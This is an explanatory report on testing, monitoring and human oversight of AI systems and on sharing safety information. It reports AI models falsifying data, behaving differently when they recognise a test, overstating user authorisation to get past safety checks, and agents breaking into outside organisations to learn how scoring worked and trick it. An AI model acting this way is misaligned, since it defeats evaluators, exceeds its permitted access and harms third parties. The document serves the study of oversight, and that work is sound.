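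Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release either, because the decision depends on how well the safeguards work. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In one supervised trial, it found unknown flaws in a web browser and broke into a test version after 29 hours, then adapted the attack to the official version in another 12. OpenAI added stronger safeguards, including limits on who can use the most dangerous abilities. After an internal advisory group made a recommendation, the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

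Finally, the developer publishes its results, which lets other people find mistakes or ask about gaps. The public card leaves out some safeguard details that could help attackers. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's medical scores because it had set up the original tests incorrectly.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

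At ten million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be far smaller, or even zero, but the test can't show whether it is. To lower the bound to ten failures a day, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

A small sample can easily miss a real problem, as one of Astra's outside tests shows. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, gave models a simulated research task and checked whether they falsified data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

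The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. A thousand variations on one prompt may all test the same weakness, so they provide less evidence than a thousand unrelated prompts. Real users write in other languages, continue for weeks, connect the model to new tools, and sometimes try hard to break it. Tests can also be harsher than ordinary use, as many of OpenAI's are, so the error can go in either direction.

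Two tests of whether Astra stays within set limits gave very different results. OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking puzzles and placed an off-limits server nearby as bait. It designed the test after a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which earlier models had seriously overstepped their limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait server in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, which fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. The bait test alone might have suggested that Astra reliably stayed within its limits, a conclusion OpenAI itself warns against drawing from the result.

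### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, so OpenAI had no score for it to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

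OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. People tend to reward agreement, and the company thinks this signal weakened another that had kept flattery in check. The user trial was a poor way to detect flattery for much the same reason, since it also measured whether people were pleased with the answers.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. These promises come from the company's own account of its mistake, and following them takes judgement. OpenAI can't cancel a launch every time a tester finds the model slightly odd, but when several experienced people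 notice something the tests don't cover, it can at least delay long enough to build a test for it.

### When the score means something else

A test for a harm may not actually measure that harm. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to work out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. The testers deliberately didn't say how many would. Some interim versions of Astra worked out the number anyway, because a label in the test's software included "single_true". The released version scored zero on this test, so the leak didn't inflate its result, but OpenAI has retired the test.

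Memorized information can distort a score too. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in using a different published flaw it had memorized. OpenAI suspects that memorized flaws inflated the score, and built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra also did much better than its predecessor on that version, which is better evidence that the ability is real.

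Sometimes a test becomes too easy to be informative. Anthropic tests how well a version of its model without safeguards can run a covert influence campaign. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range the company associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them, and because the targets were simulated people. That is reasonable, but the company still doesn't know whether the model poses a higher risk of a harm that worries both camps.

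### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and perhaps to behave differently as a result. Apollo Research (2026) notes that a model capable of deception could seem harmless during testing and act differently once people rely on it.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this, because it only makes testers more confident in an estimate that is too low. A model might misbehave in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see it misbehave in 0.1% of runs, a tenth of the true rate.

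Experimental evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. Awareness appeared in 1–2% of cases with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025. It reached 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results.

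The figures have since risen. When Apollo tested Astra at its highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of samples included written reasoning that the model might be in a test. Apollo had only three days for the work, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Models may also recognise a test without writing that they do. Anthropic therefore checks a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a situation as a test and that this affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports such signs in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed, or by how much.

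Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether UK AISI's hacking challenges were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it has correctly worked out that they aren't real, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of danger. UK AISI doesn't yet know whether this is the case.

Developers can try to make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, stopped each one before the model's last turn, and had Astra continue in a simulated workspace. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor. Astra also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned this possibility, Astra still received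 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it noticed the test, although the comparison can't rule out that it recognised the test without saying so.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer, 2025) recommends assuming from the start that a model may understand its situation. It proposes using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to check whether a good result would still be reassuring if the model were trying to pass. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, asks governments to help keep models' written reasoning readable, since much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading it. It also argues that outside evaluators need more time and access.

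### Before the release, and after it

A model can be dangerous before the public gets it. A thief could steal it, and the developer's staff may already be using it as an agent with access to code, data and other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that several kinds of misaligned behaviour are more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. If that is right, a developer that tests only the finished model, just before release, has already taken much of the risk.

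When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. The model was trying to finish its task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, so it would be easy to miss in a few thousand trials.

Anthropic now reviews models before deploying them internally. For Astra, OpenAI required alignment tests that could block internal use, then restricted access for an initial period before letting more staff use the model as a coding agent. It also paused work that didn't comply with the new safeguards.

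UK AISI suggests testing whenever a model overtakes the previous best during training, and again after major changes, such as giving it web search or other tools. It also suggests retesting when outside researchers find ways to get better performance from existing models. Apollo Research wants independent reviewers to examine the training itself for signs that a model is learning to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals by deception. The reviewers could look at confidential details and publish only their conclusion.

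A model changes throughout training, so a test result from partway through may not hold for the version that customers receive. The developer has to test that version as well, which takes time and money that a company hurrying to beat a rival will be reluctant to spend.

After release, the developer can watch for problems that testing missed. OpenAI's monitoring system reads Astra's reasoning and actions when the model uses tools, and can pause a conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour. OpenAI warns that the system can miss misbehaviour and that harm may occur before it intervenes. For some requests that reach Astra through other companies' software, the system can't link the steps together or pause the conversation automatically.

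Monitoring helps most when a failure is visible and the developer can still undo it. OpenAI could replace the overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on its own servers. It could not have done this with an open-weight model. The harm from a stolen password or a released pathogen is harder to reverse, and discrimination may not be visible in any single conversation. Reading more conversations to keep users safe also increases surveillance of them, which some critics of present harms will consider a drawback.

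## When does human oversight work?

When a monitoring system flags something harmful, developers, lawmakers and campaigners usually want a person to decide what to do about it. But "human oversight" covers several quite different jobs, and people do some of them much better than others.

### From approving actions to refusing a system

In the closest form of oversight, a person approves each action before it takes effect. For example, a benefits officer signs every refusal that software recommends, or a programmer approves each command before a coding agent runs it. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". It can stop a mistake before it hurts anyone, but the system can act only as fast as the person can review its actions.

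A human "on the loop" lets the system act and steps in when something looks wrong, like a safety driver in a self-driving car. One person can supervise far more activity this way, but nothing makes the supervisor think about any particular action, and some actions are over before anyone can react.

People can also oversee a system by deciding whether to use it, for which decisions, and within what limits. A city council does this when it chooses whether the police may use facial recognition. The council can spend months on the question and hear from experts and residents, and it doesn't have to catch individual mistakes as they happen.

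### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals mostly with the first two jobs. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, benefits and policing. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's page on *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
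- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

These measures should be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can be especially harmful to the person misidentified.

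None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

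### What a reviewer needs

A benefits officer who checks refusals recommended by software needs enough time to think about each one. With 200 cases in an eight-hour day, the officer has less than two and a half minutes per case. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

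Time to review a decision is little help without the information needed to check it. If software refused a benefit claim because of an out-of-date address, and the officer reviewing the claim looks at the same database, the refusal will seem correct. To find the mistake, the officer needs another source, such as a phone call to the claimant. The officer also needs the competence to use that information, which means knowing the benefit rules and the kinds of mistake the software tends to make.

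A reviewer who finds a mistake must have the authority to correct it. Some reviewers can only recommend a change, and others need a manager's signature to disagree with the software but not to agree with it, which makes agreeing quicker. Agreeing is also safer for reviewers, because the software gets much of the blame if they accept a bad recommendation, but they have to explain themselves if they overrule a good one.

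Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses information, competence and authority. It doesn't mention how much time reviewers should have, or what happens to reviewers who often disagree with the system. A company could therefore provide a clear display and a working stop button to staff who are too busy, or too worried about their targets, to use them.

### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and concluded that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. They defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, and when they overrule one, they often make the decision worse. Second, because this oversight doesn't work, the policies give false reassurance. An agency can defend a faulty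 algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than removing the official and letting the software decide. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human review works. It could adopt the system only after the public had a chance to examine and approve this case.

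Requiring evidence that a human reviewer helps moves the hardest decision to a point where people have more time and can ask for a trial. An agency that has already chosen a product will still want to justify it, and few members of the public will read the justification. But requiring evidence is better than assuming that a reviewer will help, because researchers can measure whether one does.

### What happens when people and AI decide together

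*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The table gives results as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. A positive figure means people and AI did better together.

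| People and AI together, compared with | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever was better alone, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Whichever was better alone, in creative tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People alone, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
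| AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but when the AI was better than people at a task, combining the two usually gave worse results than using the AI alone. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers with only 69%. In a bird identification task, people scored 81% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

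If that pattern holds, human checks will reduce accuracy on more and more tasks as AI improves, which complicates the hope that people will supervise systems far more capable than today's. But the results varied enormously between experiments, and they measure average performance, so a reviewer who made many small mistakes but prevented one disaster would score poorly.

The experiments may also have been unfair to their participants. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Participants typically did about 30 tasks in a single session, without practice, and were never told which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any conditions in which participants got that feedback.

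When participants got both feedback and explanations, the combination of person and machine tended to beat the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30), although the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. When they got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.31, from −0.48 to −0.11). None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so the comparison can't show that feedback caused the improvement. Still, people plausibly can't learn when to distrust a machine without finding out how their earlier decisions turned out. Benefits officers often don't find out, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

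People and AI can also work together without one checking the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because they made different mistakes. This suggests asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's, at least where the decision is important enough to justify the extra time.

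### When a good reviewer makes things worse

A human reviewer can catch most of a system's mistakes, leave 98% of its correct decisions alone, and still add more errors than they remove. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. The reviewer corrects 60 of those errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 198 new ones. The total rises from 100 errors to 238.

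Review breaks even when the reviewer creates as many errors as they remove. Here that means wrongly overturning 60 of the 9,900 correct decisions, or about 0.6%. In general, if a share *e* of the decisions is wrong and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, the rate of wrongful overturning has to stay below *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*). The better the software, the harder that is:

| Wrong decisions per 10,000 | Caught by a reviewer who finds 60% | Break-even rate of wrongful overturning |
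|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.06% |

A reviewer who approves everything does no harm by this measure, but gives the public a check that doesn't exist.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they aren't. The reviewer in the example introduces 198 errors while correcting 60, or 3.3 new errors for each one corrected. The review is still worthwhile if a mistake by the software does more than 3.3 times as much damage as a mistake by the reviewer. For instance, wrongly refusing someone rent money may be far worse than paying a claim that should have been rejected.

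Choosing which decisions to review also helps. Suppose the software flags the 500 decisions with its lowest confidence ratings, and these include 50 of the 100 errors. The same reviewer, looking only at those, catches 30 errors and creates nine, so the total falls from 100 to 79. This depends on how well the confidence ratings predict errors. An organisation can check that by having people review a random sample of the high-confidence decisions.

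### The school in Minab

Even an error-prone reviewer may be worth having in military targeting, because approving a bad strike can be much worse than cancelling a good one. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other death counts differ.

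*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people were working at once, and some targets were probably prepared earlier, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, but it does suggest that there was little time to reconsider.

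As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings, so the details come mainly from unnamed officials. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that some analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database didn't include them. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found that an analyst's note had been missed and that computer systems didn't exchange information.

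Other reports concern the people who could have caught the mistake. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the site and that some US Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, according to a summary by EconoTimes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

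Accounts differ on how much to blame the software. The unpublished review reportedly lists reliance on Palantir's system among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and the reduced staffing, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because software can work as designed and still pass on a false record and make it easier for busy people to believe it.

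David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision. If so, having a human in the loop did not prevent the strike. As Semafor points out, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. If the other reports are right, the reviewers also lacked the time, expertise and incentives to check the target properly.

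People might not have done better without AI. O'Connor notes that in 1988, with no AI involved, an overwhelmed crew on the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Berger and colleagues' results also suggest that checking matters, because a targeting team that never learns which strikes were mistakes can't learn when to doubt Maven.

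The public has had to wait for that check. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told reporters that the delay since then was for further examination of failures going back years, according to Egypt Independent. Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares old and new images might well have caught this mistake. But if staff trusted the first system too much, they may also trust the second too much unless someone keeps measuring how often it is wrong.

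### Agents that act faster than people can read

An AI agent can take thousands of small steps in a day. At 30 seconds each, approving 2,000 of them would take one person nearly 17 hours. Someone who clicks "allow" hundreds of times will also soon stop reading the requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in, which is sensible when there is too much to read. The figures can't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and programmers can undo most mistakes more easily than a bank or a hospital can.

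Supervisors often rely on an AI agent's own account of what it did. That account can be wrong, as when Mythos 5.1 overstated what users had authorised, so supervisors need a record of the agent's actions that the agent didn't write.

One answer is to reserve human approval for the steps that matter most. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 statement by advisers to the European Commission, says lower-risk uses can advance faster, while high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones need stronger testing and human oversight. If only 40 of the agent's 2,000 steps were hard to undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a database, a person could spend five minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. This works less well when steps that each look harmless combine to cause harm.

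People can also set firmer limits before the agent starts. In UK AISI's hacking tests, clearer instructions against internet use prevented nearly all of Astra's attacks on outside targets. Even at that reduced rate, an agent used by thousands of people would make far too many attacks, so its operators would also want to block its internet access by technical means.

### Why both camps still want people in charge

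People who worry about present harms know this evidence well, and some of them produced it. They still want human authority, partly for reasons other than accuracy. A family that loses its benefits needs someone who will listen, who can change the decision, and whom a court can hold responsible. These critics usually object that the reviewer has no real power, or that nobody asked the people affected whether they wanted the system.

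People who worry about long-term risk support human oversight for a different reason. Because alignment is unsolved, they would accept slightly worse routine decisions to keep the ability to stop a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues say it can make sense to compare people using AI with people alone where AI doesn't align with human values, or where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In their results, people using AI did well by that comparison.

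Both reasons support keeping control over whether a system runs, even where checking each decision does little good. Despite their differences, "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" could agree that current AI should not control critical systems autonomously. But this control can weaken without anyone giving it up. The Ethics Advice Mechanism warns that societies are becoming more dependent on AI as it spreads through public services and infrastructure. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers still has the legal right to switch off its software, but if it did, it would have nobody to process claims.

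## What safety information is shared, and with whom?

The people in charge of an AI system can only act on failures they know about, and the developer usually learns of them first. How much the developer should share depends on the information and who would receive it.

Developers can share information about incidents, near misses and flaws, as well as their test results and the safeguards they use. An incident is a failure that causes harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide. In a near miss, something goes wrong but luck or a safeguard prevents harm. A flaw is a weakness that could cause harm later, such as a jailbreak that works reliably.

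Each cell of the table gives something that sharing could achieve, followed by an obstacle to it.

| | The public | Regulators | Rival developers | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Customers can judge the product, but bad publicity costs sales | Officials can spot patterns, but a report may lead to a fine | Others can look for the same fault, but the reporting company looks careless | Victims can limit the damage, but they can also sue |
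| Near misses | Researchers can study the causes, but headlines may exaggerate the danger | Officials can act before anyone gets hurt, but few laws require a report | Others can fix the fault in time, but the company that speaks up gains little | People can take precautions, but the developer may not know who they are |
| Flaws | Users can avoid risky uses, but attackers learn about the flaw too | Officials can warn other organisations, but the details may leak | Companies can work on a fix together, but competition law makes them cautious | Operators can protect their systems, but an attacker may be quicker |
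| Test results | Outsiders can check the developer's claims, but published questions may end up in training data | Officials can compare models, but developers fear for their trade secrets | Others can improve their tests, but results also reveal abilities, which can worsen a race | A hospital can decide whether a model suits its patients, but a general score may tell it little |
| Safeguards | Critics can find gaps, but so can attackers | Officials can check that the developer keeps its promises, but a written promise creates liability | Others can copy what works, but the developer gives up an advantage | People whom a filter wrongly blocks can complain, but explaining the filter helps others evade it |

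Legislatures can reduce some of these obstacles. They can stop courts and regulators from using a company's report against the company, and they can clarify competition law. Rivals can generally warn each other about a flaw, but they may look like a cartel if they agree to hold back their products until someone fixes it. Reputational damage is harder to deal with, because it comes from customers learning something they would want to know. When details would help attackers, the usual practice is to first tell whoever can fix the problem and tell everyone else later.

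### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that safety warnings from one airline would reach others. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, add reports to a public database, and alert the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others to urgent hazards. The FAA generally won't fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation that they reported within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes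 or accidents.

The evidence that sharing prevents crashes is encouraging but indirect. From 1998 to 2008, while US airlines, manufacturers and regulators pooled safety data in a joint programme, the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83%. The FAA credits the programme along with new aircraft and new rules, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. The number of voluntary reports doesn't measure that effect either, because a rise could mean more hazards or just more willingness to report them.

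In cybersecurity, researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the software's maker privately, give it time to prepare a fix (often 90 days), and then publish. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Faster fixes leave attackers less time to repeat an attack, although the study did not measure attacks. Banking and other industries also run information sharing and analysis centres, which circulate warnings about current attacks so that one member can block an attacker who has just struck another. The centres' effect on repeat attacks is harder to determine, since the organisations that join may already be better defended.

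Neither system transfers neatly to AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but so few companies build frontier models that a report about an escaped agent might identify its maker even without a name. The FAA can waive the fine of a pilot who reports a mistake, but no regulator can stop customers from leaving an AI company that reports one. Users can usually install a fix for a software flaw, but a developer who hears that a rival's model cheats learns what to look for in its own models without learning how to train the behavior away.

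AI developers may also have to search for their failures. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three outside organisations only after it searched 141,006 test runs in July 2026, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). AI developers have one advantage over airlines, though, because they can keep a complete transcript of what an agent did and search it months later.

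### The Hugging Face incident

The break-ins Anthropic found were among several in 2026 in which AI agents entered other organisations' systems during training or testing. The best documented began at OpenAI in May, when agents in training started exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Despite what the team had noticed, the leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know about the messages or realise their importance. They repaired the system, and testing resumed. Within days, agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some of its private data.

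Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

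OpenAI disclosed the break-in quickly once it knew, but its first account was incomplete and partly misleading. It said the agents had broken in to get the answers to a test. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had asked to investigate, reported that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. Other developers trying to prevent a repeat needed both the early warning and the later correction.

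Several organisations acted on the early warning:

- The maker of the software that the agents had exploited released fixes, crediting OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws, according to the programmer Simon Willison's running list of such cases, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026).
- On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice on the risks of AI agents for businesses and government.
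- Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It notified the testing company involved and tried to contact the three victims on 27 July, then told the public on 30 July. It reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

The testing company was Irregular, which ran hacking exercises for several developers. Its test systems had live internet access by mistake, so models attacked real organisations, often treating them as part of the exercise. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), an Irregular spokesperson said the company notified the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew of the mistake before Anthropic's search. If so, OpenAI's disclosure probably helped Google and Meta learn about break-ins by their own models.

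Similar incidents still happened after the warning. From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement, UK AISI ran hacking tests with internet access deliberately switched on. Willison quotes its finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts, with some of the action aimed at real people. UK AISI believes no real-world harm resulted, and it published its own account in early August.

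### Who disclosed, and who waited

The table lists the main cases but leaves out UK AISI's tests. "Unclear" means that by the time the case became public, the developer had not said when it learned of the activity.

| What happened | When | When the developer learned | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July |
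| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| An OpenAI model broke into a website during Irregular's tests | Reportedly May | Late July | OpenAI, early August |
| A Meta model broke into another company | Reportedly May | Late July | A news report, then Meta on 5 August |
| A Google model broke into three companies | May | Late July | A news report, then Google on 18 September |
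| An Anthropic model broke into a fourth organisation | January | August | Anthropic, in a later report |
| OpenAI agents used a German wiki to exchange messages | From May | Unclear | Outside researchers and Reuters in September, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, which distributes software | May | Unclear | Outside researchers, September |

Google contacted the companies its Gemini model had broken into, but The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the break-ins did not require public disclosure. According to Willison, Google's reasons were that the model had done no harm and had stopped as soon as it determined the companies were real. Aviation's reporting system exists to collect cases like this, where something went badly wrong but the outcome was mild.

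Because the announcements came separately, the public couldn't see what the cases had in common. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one badly configured test is a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four companies losing control of four models would show what AI can do. The supplier's role explains only part of what happened, since Irregular wasn't involved in the Hugging Face breach. One Anthropic model also carried on attacking after working out that its target was real.

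OpenAI gave a different reason for its silence about the wiki. It considered the case similar to ones it had already disclosed and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. After the news broke, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents. It could have searched months earlier if someone had told it what to look for.

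Companies that disclose incidents also attract questions from lawmakers. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter in August, soon after Meta confirmed its break-in and while Google's break-in was still secret. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says OpenAI refused to answer.

Sharing information with an outsider can also improve a company's own search for incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic found its fourth case, the earliest of the four, while gathering material for METR. The company's July search had missed a batch of transcripts.

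### The Forum and the databases

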